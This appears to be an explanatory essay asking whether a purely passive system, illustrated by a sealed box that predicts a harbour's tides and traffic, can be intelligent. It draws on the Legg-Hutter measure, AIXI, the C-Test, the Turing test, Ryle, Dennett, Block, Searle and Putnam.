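# Passive and active agents: does intelligence require interaction with the environment?

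## What a passive agent is, and the three questions about it

A passive agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings but never affects what it takes in next. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about whether such a system could be intelligent, and about whether anyone outside it could tell. Some of the disagreement is over what intelligence is, but a good deal of it comes from people answering different questions as if they were the same one.

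A hypothetical case helps separate the questions. Engineers bolt a sealed box to a harbour wall, with a camera, a microphone and a pressure gauge below the waterline. Over the years, the machinery inside comes to track the harbour so closely that its internal state on any morning almost always correctly predicts the height of the next tide and the hour each ferry and trawler will arrive. The box has no screen, speaker or radio, never sends out a signal, and looks inert to anyone walking along the quay.

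### Agents, environments and world models

An agent, in the broad sense, is a system that receives information from an environment and can produce outputs. Its environment is everything outside it that it can receive information from or affect. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) formalize this as an exchange in which the environment sends the agent perceptions and the agent sends back actions. They define the agent as a rule that takes the whole history of perceptions and actions and gives a probability for each possible next action. The definition doesn't specify how the agent works internally.

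"Passive agent" can sound like a contradiction because "agent" comes from the Latin *agere*, to do, as *What is an intelligent system?* (2020) points out. Some definitions would exclude the harbour box. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, require an autonomous agent to act on its environment in a way that affects what it senses later. A thermostat meets this requirement because its switching changes the temperature it later measures. A payroll program reads inputs and writes outputs but does not meet it, because its outputs would not normally alter what it reads next. The harbour box fails for the same reason. It fits even the broad definition loosely, since it "can produce outputs" only in the sense that its internal state could drive a speaker if it had one.

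Whether we use the word "agent" matters little, though, because someone could refuse to call the box an agent and still wonder whether it is intelligent. Franklin and Graesser themselves quote Russell and Norvig's textbook, which treats the notion of an agent as a tool for analysing systems, not an absolute division of the world.

The box clearly has a world model, an internal structure from which a system can predict its environment. The model is distinct from the harbour itself and may be wrong about it. *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) also separates the true environment from the agent's "environment model", which the agent typically learns and which is often only approximate. In that paper, however, an environment model gives the probabilities of perceptions *conditional on the agent's actions*. The box has no actions, so its model need only predict what will come next and may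 contain nothing about what would follow if someone held the lock gates shut. Holding them shut would be an intervention, which means setting a variable from outside instead of observing the value it happens to take. *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes active systems from others by intervention, saying that active systems "do not merely respond, but intervene".

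### The predictor and the silent system

So far the box has been a silent system, a passive agent that produces no output. Suppose the engineers now add a small display that shows its forecasts, and only a clerk who never mentions them to anyone can see it. The box is still passive because its forecasts don't affect what it observes, but it is now a predictor, a passive agent that outputs forecasts.

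Hutter writes in *Universal Sequential Decisions in Unknown Environments*, "Prediction means guessing the future, but not influencing it." Let xₜ be what the system observes at step t and yₜ be its output. For a predictor, the probability of the next observation depends only on earlier observations, μ(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁), while for an acting agent it also depends on the outputs, μ(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁, y₁ … yₜ). A system is passive when, given its earlier observations, its outputs don't change the probability of the next one.

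One kind of system falls awkwardly between passive and active. Hutter describes one whose loss depends on its output, although the output doesn't affect the sequence it is predicting. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* calls an environment "passive" when the agent's output does not influence it, but acknowledges in a footnote that the reward does depend on the output. If the clerk scored the box's forecasts for accuracy and fed the scores back into it, the forecasts still wouldn't affect the tides, but they would affect what the box observes, so strictly it would be just barely active.

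The distinction between the predictor and the silent system matters because many arguments hold for one and fail for the other. The objection that nobody could ever tell what is in the box is serious for the silent box but weak for the one with a display, since the clerk can compare a year of forecasts with a year of arrivals. The objection that a system that has never intervened cannot know what causes what applies equally to both. The distinction also matters for definitions of knowledge. The textbook section *Acting with Reasoning* defines knowledge as the information about a domain "that is used for acting in that domain". Printing a forecast might just count as acting, but by this definition the silent box knows nothing about the harbour. Legg and Hutter lean the same way when they ask whether a library is intelligent because it contains so much, and suggest that information nobody can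 put to effective use is merely data. Unlike a library, though, the silent box works out Thursday's tide from Wednesday's. People who disagree about the box disagree partly about whether this internal use is enough.

A predictor also stays passive only while its forecasts don't affect what it observes. If the clerk tells the harbourmaster about a forecast, and the harbourmaster holds back a ferry because of it, the forecast has changed what the camera sees. In *Advanced nonagent*, Yudkowsky describes a standard agent as a loop: it observes, builds a model, forecasts the effects of its possible actions, chooses among them by their consequences, and carries out the choice. He warns that restricting an AI to text, which people may treat as mere suggestion, does not necessarily break the loop, because the AI acts through the text and its readers are part of the environment it acts on. The harbour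 box observes, models and does some forecasting, but never forecasts the effects of its own actions. A display would not by itself add the missing steps, but the box's passivity would then depend on whether the clerk kept the forecasts private.

### Three reasons for doing nothing

The description of the box doesn't explain why it does nothing. According to the textbook chapter *Agents Situated in Environments*, what an agent does depends on its prior knowledge, its past experience, the stimuli it receives, its goals and its abilities. An agent does nothing if it lacks the right stimulus, goals or abilities, and these three cases are quite different even though they look the same from outside.

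An agent may be passive because it has no occasion to act. Suppose the box has a siren and the aim of keeping ships off the breakwater, but no ship has come near in twenty years. Legg and Hutter describe an extreme case, an intricate environment in which the reward is always at its maximum whatever the agent does, so doing nothing is as good a policy as any. The box with the siren would act if a ship came near, and we could test this by taking a boat toward the breakwater.

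A passive agent may have no inclination to act. If the box keeps its siren but loses its aim, it stays silent even when ships hit the breakwater in full view of its camera. "It would act if it could" is false of this box, because it can act and doesn't. The weaker claim "it would act if it had a reason to" doesn't help, because it is true of almost anything with a siren attached.

Or it may have no means of acting, like the original box. It is then doubtful that "it would if it could", and how doubtful depends on what else the box contains. If it contains an aim and a procedure for choosing signals to serve that aim, adding a siren would let it act, and the phrase describes it well. *Unsuccessful agents* makes a similar argument about agents in general: if being an agent is a matter of structure, a working utility maximiser (a program that picks whatever it calculates will best serve its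 goals) remains an agent even where it cannot succeed. The piece grants that researchers who define agents by behaviour may find this idea contradictory. If the box contains only a world model, nothing in it determines when a siren should sound, so it would stay silent even with one attached.

Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, discuss a measure that separates having means from using them. An agent's *empowerment* is the greatest influence it could have over its own future observations:

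max over λ in Λ of I(A₁…Aₙ → O₁…Oₙ)

Here Λ is a set of possible agents, the A's are actions and the O's are observations. I is directed information, which sums over all steps the information that the actions so far provide about the latest observation, beyond what earlier observations provide. The paper's example is a car, which has more empowerment with a full tank than with an empty one because it can bring about more outcomes. Since the formula takes a maximum, this holds even while the car is parked in the garage. Similarly, the box with a siren has more empowerment than the box without one, even though it has no aim.

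*Plasticity*, the other term in their title, measures how much influence can flow in the opposite direction, from the agent's observations to the signals it emits. A predictor therefore has plasticity without empowerment. A system that emits nothing has neither, even if its internal state changes every day, because plasticity only includes effects on output. Abel and colleagues speculate that a system is an agent if and only if it has some plasticity and some empowerment.

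The measure depends on the choice of Λ, the set over which the maximum is taken, and any claim about what a system "could" do depends on a similar choice. The siren gives the box some empowerment if Λ contains every program that might run in the box, but the maximum is zero if Λ contains only the program now installed, which never touches the siren.

### Capability and performance

Capability is what a system could do under suitable conditions, and performance is what it does under the conditions it is in. The contrast comes from linguistics. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*, Chomsky (1965) separated competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, from performance, the use of that language in concrete situations, which is affected by limited memory, distraction and changes of plan mid-sentence. One of his example sentences begins "the man who the boy who the students recognized pointed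 out". This construction is grammatical, but people avoid it and have trouble understanding it, which he attributes to factors such as limits of memory. Judging a listener's knowledge of English by that difficulty would therefore underestimate it.

Chomsky also concluded that observed use of language, and even dispositions to respond, may be evidence about the underlying knowledge but "cannot constitute the actual subject matter of linguistics". So competence in his sense underlies capability, which is what a system *would do*. One can accept that capability differs from performance without accepting that anything further underlies capability.

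It is unclear what counts as "suitable conditions". Turning on a light so that a camera can see is clearly allowed, and replacing the program clearly is not, because the capability would then belong to the replacement. Adding a display to the silent box falls somewhere between. A reasonable test is whether the addition only outputs what the box had already computed or does part of the computation itself. This test does not always give a clear answer, because something must translate the internal state into times and tide heights, and a sophisticated enough translator might be doing the predicting.

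Observers usually see an agent's performance and want to know its capability. Apparent intelligence is the intelligence an observer is justified in attributing from the available evidence, so it varies with the observer. An engineer with the design documents may be justified in attributing a lot of intelligence to the silent box. A passing sailor has no grounds for attributing any, but also isn't entitled to conclude that the box has none. Legg and Hutter make a similar point about standard intelligence tests, which measure what people know and can solve at one sitting. Someone with a great capacity to learn but little schooling may score badly, and it would be a mistake to class that person as unintelligent if the capacity to learn is what counts.

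### The three questions

With these terms in hand, "does intelligence require interaction?" comes apart into three questions:

- The constitutive question: is acting part of what intelligence is?
- The developmental question: does a system need to act in order to acquire intelligence?
- The evidential question: does a system need to act in order to show its intelligence to others?

A person can answer yes to any one of the three questions and no to the other two. For example, a retired pilot might think that the silent box understands the harbour and learned all of it by watching, but that nobody will ever find this out without some signal. She answers yes only to the evidential question. Legg and Hutter allow for something close to her view when they remark that an agent with no goal, or no desire to affect its environment, might be intelligent "in an abstract sense", though unobservably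 so and to no practical effect. *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* raises the same difficulty by asking how you would test someone's claim that knowledge is accumulating in a particular region of a closed physical system.

Her neighbour has read *Intelligence requires agency* (2023), an extract from Kevin Mitchell's book *Free Agents*. Mitchell argues that passive observation cannot yield an understanding of causes, because however regularly Y follows X, the only way to know that X causes Y is to prevent X and see whether Y still happens. The neighbour concludes that the box could never have become intelligent by watching, so he answers yes to the developmental question. But he has no objection to a sealed box as such. If the finished state of a machine that had spent ten years directing harbour traffic were copied into it, he would call the box intelligent from the first day,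 on the basis of the copying records alone.

A third observer answers yes to the constitutive question. She holds that intelligence consists in dealing with things, so the box has none while it stays sealed. She also thinks that it has learned everything it needs by watching, and that an engineer could tell from the wiring that it would guide ships well the moment someone connected it to the harbour lights. The three questions are not wholly independent, because if acting is part of intelligence, a box that never acts has no intelligence to acquire or show. But she can still deny that the box needed practice beforehand, or that anyone must watch it at work before predicting how well it will do.

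General accounts of intelligence disagree on the constitutive question. On one account, intelligence is what a system does, and Legg and Hutter measure it by how well an agent achieves goals across many environments. On another, intelligence is how a system is organised internally, which allows for a mind with no behaviour at all. On the third, whose best-known form is enactivism, intelligence is a way of interacting with a world, so a system that only receives input is not intelligent, however good its forecasts are.

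## Intelligence judged by what a system does

People judged one another's intelligence by watching and listening long before anyone knew what neurons were. Those who define intelligence by behaviour argue that if good answers and well-chosen actions are enough for us to call a person intelligent, they should be enough for a machine, whatever is inside it.

### Turing's test

Alan Turing opened *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) by asking whether machines can think. He considered the question too vague to discuss usefully and replaced it with a game. A judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to work out which is which. The machine passes if judges can't reliably tell. One objection is that a machine might produce the right words without thinking. Turing replied that by this standard nobody could know that anyone else thinks either, because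 the only way to be certain would be to be that person. Instead, we follow what he called a "polite convention" that everyone thinks, and he saw no good reason not to extend it to a machine that talks as well as we do.

Turing accepted that a machine might fail the game and still think, because it might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. He called this a strong objection, but thought we could set it aside as long as some machine could play the game well. The silent harbour box fails because it never types a word, but Turing's argument doesn't make that failure evidence that it doesn't think. Legg and Hutter make a similar complaint about how the game treats machines that do talk. Such a machine may have to fake typing errors and slow arithmetic to pass, so they argue that the game tests humanness more than intelligence. They also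 describe a contest in which a judge mistook a human for a machine because the human knew too much about Shakespeare.

Mitropolsky (2026), in *What is Intelligence?*, drops the human standard by letting any system be the judge. The test for comparing agents A and B has an instance of B converse with a partner that is equally likely to be another B or an A pretending to be a B. The first B then guesses which it was. A ranks as at least as intelligent as B if the guess is correct with probability at most ½ + ε, for some small margin ε. The idea is that an A that can pass for a B under questioning by a B can do whatever a B can do.

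Mitropolsky suggests that this may be the only possible definition of relative intelligence, because we can only observe from outside, and two situations that nobody can tell apart by any means are the same situation. That principle is plausible, but the experiment only allows conversation, and someone who could open the machines could tell apart many pairs that no conversation could. The silent box also does badly under this definition. Any judge that talks would recognise it at once, so it cannot rank level with anything that talks. When the box itself is the judge, it never guesses correctly because it never guesses, so everything ranks as at least as intelligent as the box. The same is true of a rock, so the box and the rock rank as equally intelligent.

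### Dispositions and the intentional stance

Turing proposed a test without saying what intelligence is. Gilbert Ryle had offered an account a year earlier, in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He argued that to call people intelligent, or to say that they know something, is largely to say what they are disposed to do. Someone who knows French would understand a French newspaper if handed one, much as brittle glass would shatter if struck. Both statements can remain true for years without anyone striking the glass or handing her a newspaper, and she still knows French when she is asleep. So a behavioural account of intelligence doesn't require an intelligent person to be constantly behaving.

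Ryle's best argument is a regress. Suppose that a chess move is intelligent only because a private act of planning came before it. Planning can also go well or badly, so if intelligent planning needs its own earlier private act, that act needs another, and the player could never make a move. Ryle concluded that the intelligence lies in how the player makes the move. This argument works well against the idea that every intelligent act follows an intelligent rehearsal, but less well against the view that intelligence is a matter of internal organisation, because organisation isn't a further act, and how a player makes a move may well depend on it.

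The sleeping French speaker would answer if someone woke her, but the silent box would have to be partly rebuilt before it could answer anything. The comparison with brittle glass gives no rule for how much a system may be rebuilt when we judge what it "would" do. Ryle accepted that people can think in silence, but he held that they learn to do so only after learning to talk sensibly aloud. On that view, a system that never spoke would have no way to start thinking silently. This claim is about how thinking develops, and one could accept his account of dispositions without it.

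Daniel Dennett held that a system really has beliefs and desires if treating it as a rational agent that has them reliably predicts much of its behaviour. No further fact about its inner workings is needed. He called this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance, and from the 1970s he distinguished it from predictions based on a system's physical make-up or its design. Someone playing against a chess computer, for example, predicts its next move by assuming that it knows the rules and wants to win, and then working out its best move, rather than by tracing voltages or reading its code.

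Dennett saw that too many things might count as having beliefs if the only test were whether attributing beliefs to them predicts their behaviour. We could say that the lectern in his lecture hall believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and we would always be right that it will stay put. He excluded the lectern because we could already predict that without attributing beliefs to it. The silent box is in much the same position, since crediting it with knowledge of the tides doesn't help an observer predict that it will continue to do nothing. If the box has a display, a clerk can use the stance to predict what it will show on Thursday by asking what a well-informed pilot would expect the tides to do that day. An engineer might find the stance useful even for predicting the silent box's internal states, but she would then no longer be judging the box from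 the outside.

### The Legg-Hutter measure

Legg and Hutter turned the outside view into a formula. They started from ten definitions of intelligence by psychologists and found that nearly all treat it as a property of an individual interacting with an environment, connect it with success at some goal, and emphasise learning in situations the individual could not have anticipated. Legg and Hutter condensed these into a sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." The formal version is

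Υ(π) = Σ over μ in E of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, treated as a policy, a rule for choosing actions based on its history. Each μ is an environment, a similar rule that gives the probability of each possible next perception. Each perception includes a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible. E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of π in μ, so it lies between 0 and 1.

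K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed reference computer. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, while a long random string has no description much shorter than itself. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for every extra bit. Some weighting is needed because nobody can take a plain average over infinitely many environments, and Legg and Hutter chose this one to reward agents that prefer simple explanations. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but we consider 10 the intelligent answer because the rule behind it is simpler.

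Since the sum covers every environment in E, a specialised system scores badly. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would get high reward in the chess environment and almost none elsewhere. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that records which actions have brought reward after which observations. The harbour box would also score badly, even with a display, because it has information about only one harbour.

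A simple example shows how the formula scores systems that do nothing. Suppose there are only three environments. Each has a lever and opens with its own signal, so a policy can respond differently to each. The first has a complexity of 2 bits and gives a reward of 1 for pulling the lever at once. The second has a complexity of 3 bits and gives a reward of 1 for waiting until a bell rings and then pulling the lever. The third has a complexity of 4 bits and gives a reward of 1 for leaving the lever alone.

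| System | Pull at once (weight 1/4) | Pull after the bell (weight 1/8) | Leave it alone (weight 1/16) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/16 |
| Silent system with a perfect world model | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/16 |
| Agent that always pulls at once | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Agent that earns full reward everywhere | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7/16 |

Even if the silent system can predict exactly what each lever does and when the bell will ring, it scores the same as the rock. An agent that pulls every lever without looking scores four times as much. Adding more environments could never separate the silent system from the rock, because the formula defines an agent by its outputs. The two have the same outputs after every possible history, so the formalism treats them as the same agent.

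The formalism also cannot represent an agent that has no output. The agent sends a symbol at every step, so scoring a rock requires treating "nothing" as one of the symbols. Doing nothing is then a policy like any other, and it is a good one in some environments, such as one that rewards the agent for not pulling a lever.

Inactivity alone does not lower an agent's score either, because Υ adds up what the agent would earn in every environment, including those it will never meet. The box that guards the breakwater with a siren keeps its score through twenty years without a ship, because its policy includes sounding the siren when one comes. An agent's score falls to the rock's only if the agent would stay idle in every environment. In the terms introduced earlier, Υ measures capability rather than performance, but only capability that the system's present outputs could express, so a system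 with no means of acting gets the same score as one with no inclination to act.

The exact scores depend on the reference computer. If another computer required 2 bits to specify the leave-it-alone environment and 4 to specify the pull-at-once environment, the rock would score 1/4 and the thoughtless lever-puller 1/16. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing the reference computer can change how agents rank, though they expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, are more concerned about the weighting, since they estimate that the sixteen or so environments of 4 bits or fewer would have about 95% of the total weight.

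### Passive and active environments

Legg and Hutter place their measure beside earlier work in a small table:

| | Universal agent | Universal test |
|---|---|---|
| Passive environment | Solomonoff induction | C-Test |
| Active environment | AIXI | Universal intelligence |

Solomonoff induction is an ideal method of prediction for passive environments, where the agent's output can affect at most its reward. It takes every program that would have produced the data so far, gives shorter programs more weight by the same halving rule, and combines their predictions of what comes next. AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, extends this to environments that respond to the agent. It weighs every environment consistent with its history, works out what each course of action would lead to, and picks the action with the highest expected future reward, so no agent has a higher Υ.

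No computer could run AIXI, the agent with the highest score. In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring observe that a real agent designed to maximise the measure "would compute forever, never taking any action at all", because the measure ignores computing time. They prefer a model in which the environment runs the agent's computations, so an agent affects its environment just by calculating. In that model, even the harbour box isn't perfectly passive, since its circuits slightly warm the water around its pressure gauge.

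The C-Test, which Hernández-Orallo devised in the late 1990s, looks like part of an IQ test. One item is the series a, d, g, j, and the answer is m. A harder one is a, a, z, c, y, e, x, where two series alternate and the answer is g. Unlike an IQ test, the C-Test uses a formula to set the difficulty of each item. The formula takes the smallest sum of a program's length and the logarithm of its running time, among all programs that produce the series. A computer can calculate this value, but not K. The two items above have complexities of 9 and 12. The test uses only series for which one explanation is much simpler than any other, so there is little room for dispute about the answer. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe report that people's scores correlated highly with their scores on a conventional IQ test.

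Legg and Hutter's main criticism of the C-Test is that it is limited to passive environments. They make the point most sharply about another test, proposed by W. D. Smith, when they write that succeeding in the real world takes more than being "an insightful spectator". They are surely right about success, but the spectator's insight could still be intelligence, and their own work suggests that it is at least part of it. They illustrate their framework with a game in which a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and keeps the coins if the guess is right. The guess is purely a prediction, since it has no effect on the coins, and environments of this kind are in E and contribute to Υ. AIXI also contains a predictor, which it uses for planning. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe likewise write that active environments require the same inductive and predictive abilities as passive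 ones, together with planning and more developed attention and memory.

A proposal by Matthew Mahoney suggests that the gap between predicting and acting may sometimes be small. Mahoney would replace Turing's game with a test of how far a program can compress text. Compressing well requires predicting well, because a program can give short codes only to continuations it rates as likely. A program that compressed dialogue extremely well could predict the likely replies at each point in a conversation, and could hold the conversation if it also had a simple procedure for choosing among them. Legg and Hutter accept that such a program could pass Turing's test, but they doubt that a powerful compressor would easily become a general-purpose agent.

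One could still object that prediction is only an ingredient of intelligence, and that a system that can do nothing else is not even slightly intelligent. The C-Test's correlation with IQ is weaker evidence against this than it seems, because everyone who took the test could also plan and act. In 2003, Sanghi and Dowe wrote a small program that scored fairly well on many IQ tests but was useless for almost anything else. However, that program was a narrow specialist in puzzles, unlike a system that could predict any computable sequence. The spectator complaint therefore supports the view that prediction is only part of intelligence, but gives little reason to exclude it altogether. It also doesn't change the case of the silent box, because even the C-Test requires someone to write down an answer, such as "m".

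### Interactive tests, interfaces and potential

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe wanted a test that could be run in practice on any kind of subject. Υ is unsuitable because it involves infinitely many environments and a complexity that no computer can calculate. A random sample of environments is also unsuitable, because many of the simplest ones give the same reward whatever the agent does and so can't distinguish intelligent agents from unintelligent ones. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore add two requirements. An environment must be *reward-sensitive*, meaning that at every point the agent has at least two courses of action that lead to different total rewards within a set number of steps. They say that this rules out situations in which the agent can only be a passive "observer". An environment must also be *balanced*, meaning that rewards run from −1 to 1 and an agent acting at random has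 an expected reward of 0.

Even these requirements do not guarantee that a mindless policy does badly in a particular environment. In one of their balanced examples, a white ball and a black ball sit in two of three cells. Pressing the button under the white ball gives a reward of 1, and pressing the one under the black ball gives −1. The white ball is in the first cell half the time and the black ball never is. A robot that always presses the first button averages ½, and one that always presses the second averages −¼. Doing nothing is also a fixed policy that scores well in some environments and badly in others, so it takes a large and varied set of environments to reveal that it is mindless. Developers of current interactive benchmarks for AI systems follow much the same reasoning.

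*On the universality of cognitive tests* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2013) describes an early experiment that gave people and standard learning algorithms the same exercises from a simplified version of the test. The people did not clearly do better. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo concluded that the prototype did not measure intelligence properly, rather than that the algorithms were as intelligent as the people. They listed possible reasons, including that its patterns were too simple and that it involved no social behaviour. This is a sensible way to calibrate a test, but it means that they already had an idea of who was more intelligent and corrected the behavioural measure to agree with it.

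The same paper separates the task from the interface, the form in which a subject receives the task and gives answers. A universal test keeps the task fixed and adapts the interface to each subject. A fair interface neither adds information about the task nor hides any. People do much better at one of these exercises when it appears as pictures than as a string of characters, although the information is identical. Outputs matter too, and Dowe and Hernández-Orallo say it would be wrong to deny Stephen Hawking's intelligence because he could produce few words, slowly and by unusual means. By this reasoning, a display for the silent box could be a fair interface as long as it doesn't do the predicting itself. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo also note that translating between interfaces may require computation, so a fair interface must keep that computation small.

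Υ gives the silent box the same score as a rock and gives the box with a display a higher score, though the engineers added only a screen. A defender of the outside view can reply that the two boxes are different agents, which is true by definition, or that the silent box also counts as intelligent because a simple, accurate interface would reveal good forecasts. The second reply is more plausible, but it credits the box for something inside it rather than for what it does.

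We can also judge a system by its *potential* ability, an idea that Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2013) apply to machines in *On potential cognitive abilities in the machine kingdom*. They point out that we usually judge animals and people by what they could become, and explain potential as how quickly and how probably a subject would attain an ability. This separates the silent box from the rock. Neither can warn ships, but the box might soon learn to if it had a siren and some training, while no amount of training would help the rock. Speed and likelihood are both essential. Hernández-Orallo (2017), in *Cognitive Development and Potential*, says that every ability is a potential, and asks whether a universal Turing machine, a computer that can run any program, could acquire any ability if we ignored speed. If so, a blank computer would have the potential for everything, and we could not use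 potential to distinguish it from others of its kind without considering speed.

This literature already treats an ability as a little more than behaviour. *AI Evaluation* (2014) defines a cognitive ability as a property that allows individuals to perform well in a range of information-processing tasks, and adds that they perform worse without it. On that definition, we detect an ability through the performance it makes possible.

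### The look-up table and the Chinese room

Ned Block objected in 1981 that seemingly intelligent behaviour might have the wrong cause. He imagined programmers writing out every sensible conversation that could take place within a fixed length of time. Their machine searches this list for a conversation that begins with the exchange so far and types its next line. It would pass Turing's test, but all the intelligence on display would be the programmers'. If intelligence were simply the capacity for certain behaviour, the machine would have to be intelligent, and it seems not to be. Block's argument doesn't depend on building the machine, which would be impossible. If a judge had only a thousand possible remarks at each turn, forty turns would allow 10¹²⁰ different conversations, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

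Legg and Hutter call their approach "unabashedly functional". An agent with a very high Υ operates successfully in a wide range of environments, and they don't mind whether it does so by a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table. Although Υ covers infinitely many environments, a large enough finite table of AIXI's choices would come as close to the maximum score as anyone liked. This is because the environments' weights shrink and no environment gives a total reward above 1, so a finite number of environments over a finite number of steps accounts for nearly all of any agent's score.

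Other responses give up some of the outside view. Dowe proposed also requiring a machine to have a compressed representation of the subject it is talking about, which excludes look-up tables but is a condition on the machine's internals. Limiting a machine's resources stays closer to the outside view. Orseau and Ring combine Legg's measure with Stuart Russell's *bounded optimality*, which considers only the policies that a given computer can run in the time available. If memory is also limited, the table doesn't fit, so a small machine that does well in many environments must be doing something cleverer than looking up answers. Legg and Hutter reject resource limits as part of the definition of intelligence, arguing that a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. They may be right, but the limit is still useful when behaviour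 is treated as evidence of intelligence. Block's machine is a serious problem for the claim that behaviour constitutes intelligence, but it hardly affects whether behaviour is evidence of intelligence, because an observer talking to a machine of ordinary size can be sure that it isn't Block's machine.

In his Chinese room argument of 1980, John Searle imagined himself in a room with an English rule book for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and by following the rules he passes out answers as good as a native speaker's. He understands no Chinese, and he argued that a computer running the same program would understand none either, since it would be doing only what he does. Many critics reply that the whole system of man, book and room understands Chinese. Legg and Hutter don't need to settle that question, because they argue that if understanding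 makes no difference to performance, it has no practical importance and it isn't even clear how to define it, and that if it does make a difference, their measure Υ already captures it in part.

This is a good defence of Υ as a guide for engineers, which is how Legg and Hutter present it, since they want to build powerful and flexible machines. It is a weaker defence of the claim that intelligence is nothing more than what a system does. They say that consciousness and similar properties would be irrelevant to their goal if they had no measurable effect, but that this is not the same as saying that they don't exist. They allow the same for intelligence when they remark that an agent with no desire to affect anything might still be intelligent in an abstract sense. Their argument therefore shows that the silent box is no use to the harbourmaster as installed, but not that it has no intelligence.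 Block and Searle describe systems in which the wrong thing produces the right behaviour, whereas Hilary Putnam and Galen Strawson imagine beings with rich mental lives and no corresponding behaviour at all. An appeal to practical importance does even less to rule out such beings.

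## Intelligence as inner organisation, with or without action

Many philosophers who reject the outside view hold that to be intelligent is to be organised inside in a certain way. This organisation usually produces good answers and well-chosen actions, but they are only signs of it, as a rash is a sign of measles infection. A patient is infected for days before any rash appears, and if these philosophers are right, a system could have the organisation without ever acting. The best-known arguments for this conclusion describe imaginary beings whose minds don't show in what they do.

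### Pain without pain behaviour

In *Brains and Behavior*, Putnam (1965) attacks logical behaviourism, the doctrine that statements about minds are really statements about actual and possible behaviour. By then few philosophers thought that anyone could translate "she is in pain" into a list of movements. Many still held a weaker claim, that the meaning of the word "pain" guarantees some connection between being in pain and behaving in certain ways. Putnam thinks that even this is false, and he begins his argument by comparing pain with disease.

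When doctors discovered that a virus causes polio, they concluded that some patients with all the textbook symptoms had never had polio, because they didn't have the virus. "Polio" had always meant whatever disease normally produces those symptoms, so a patient could have either the disease or the symptoms without the other. Putnam argues that pain is related to wincing in much the same way, because "causes are not logical constructions out of their effects". We explain the word "pain" by pointing to people who wince and cry out, but the pain is what makes them do so.

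An invented case can count against behaviourism because the doctrine needs pain and behaviour to be necessarily connected. Smoke from a house is good evidence of a fire, but a house can smoke without being on fire. Speaks (2006) explains in *Some objections to behaviorism* that if pain simply is a pattern of behaviour, the two must go together as strictly as being a bachelor and being unmarried. One coherent story about pain without the behaviour is then enough to refute the doctrine.

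Putnam tells several such stories, each removing more of the behaviour. His "super-Spartans" feel pain and dislike it as much as we do, but they think it shameful to show it. After years of training, the adults never wince, sweat or clench their fists, and they mention even agonising pain only in a calm, pleasant voice. A behaviourist might answer that their children still cry, which gives the species a natural expression of pain. So Putnam supposes that after millions of years the children are born speaking the language and sharing their parents' views about wincing. If one adult then gave up the ideology and began to scream when hurt, he might tell us that his pains were no worse than before. The behaviourist would have to say that we can properly attribute pain to the whole species only because this one man lived. That is hard to believe, since his conversion changed nothing in anyone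 else.

The super-Spartans still report their pains, but Putnam's "X-worlders" don't, and they even pretend not to know what the word "pain" means. An X-worlder may think that he will scream if the pain lasts another minute, and that screaming would disgrace his family, but he says nothing. If this story contains no hidden contradiction, then "he is in pain" alone implies nothing about his behaviour, not even what he will probably do.

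The effects of a mental state depend on the person's other mental states. Lecture notes from the University of Liverpool give an everyday example: someone who believes it is cold will put on a scarf only if she wants to stay warm, and someone who wants to stay warm will put one on only if she believes it is cold. In a footnote, Putnam says much the same about preferences. We can't predict how a creature will behave from one of its preferences unless we also know its other preferences and its beliefs. Nor can we tell from the preference whether the creature is made of carbon or silicon. When we say that a creature has a preference, we are describing its *functional organisation*, the way its states affect one another, and the same organisation can produce almost any behaviour in some circumstances.

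Putnam's argument is convincing about pain, but it does not yet show anything about a system that never acts. X-worlders presumably farm, argue and bring up children, and hiding every pain for a lifetime takes a good deal of intelligence, so their behaviour still shows that they are intelligent. The comparison with polio also leaves open whether intelligence is one kind of organisation or several. As Putnam notes, the definition "whatever normally produces these symptoms" fits a disease with one cause or with several. If we define intelligence as whatever normally produces good answers and well-chosen actions, we may find that many quite different kinds of organisation do so.

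### Reading the X-worlders' minds

A behaviourist may object that nobody could test the story, since X-worlders behave exactly like people who have no idea what pain is. Putnam replies that this only rules out testing it by overt behaviour, and that we could also look at their brains.

Putnam imagines that scientists discover a new kind of wave coming from human brains, the "V-wave", and a fairly simple way of decoding it into English. When they try this on ordinary people, the decoded sentences match what those people are thinking. The same method also turns the X-worlders' V-waves into coherent English, including complaints about pain. A random process would not produce page after page of sensible sentences. Putnam accepts that a simpler signal, such as an electrical spike that always accompanies pain in humans and also appears in X-worlders, would prove little, because X-worlders might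 not be normal human beings and almost anything might cause a spike.

The behaviourist can still object that the method has worked only on people who can confirm the results. Putnam replies by comparing it to how we infer that the sun contains cadmium. The sun's light has the spectral lines that heated cadmium produces on earth, and nobody thinks we must first heat cadmium on the sun. The inference is good because it fits a large body of physics and no other explanation is likely. In his view, scientists need to rule out only reasonable alternatives, not ridiculous ones.

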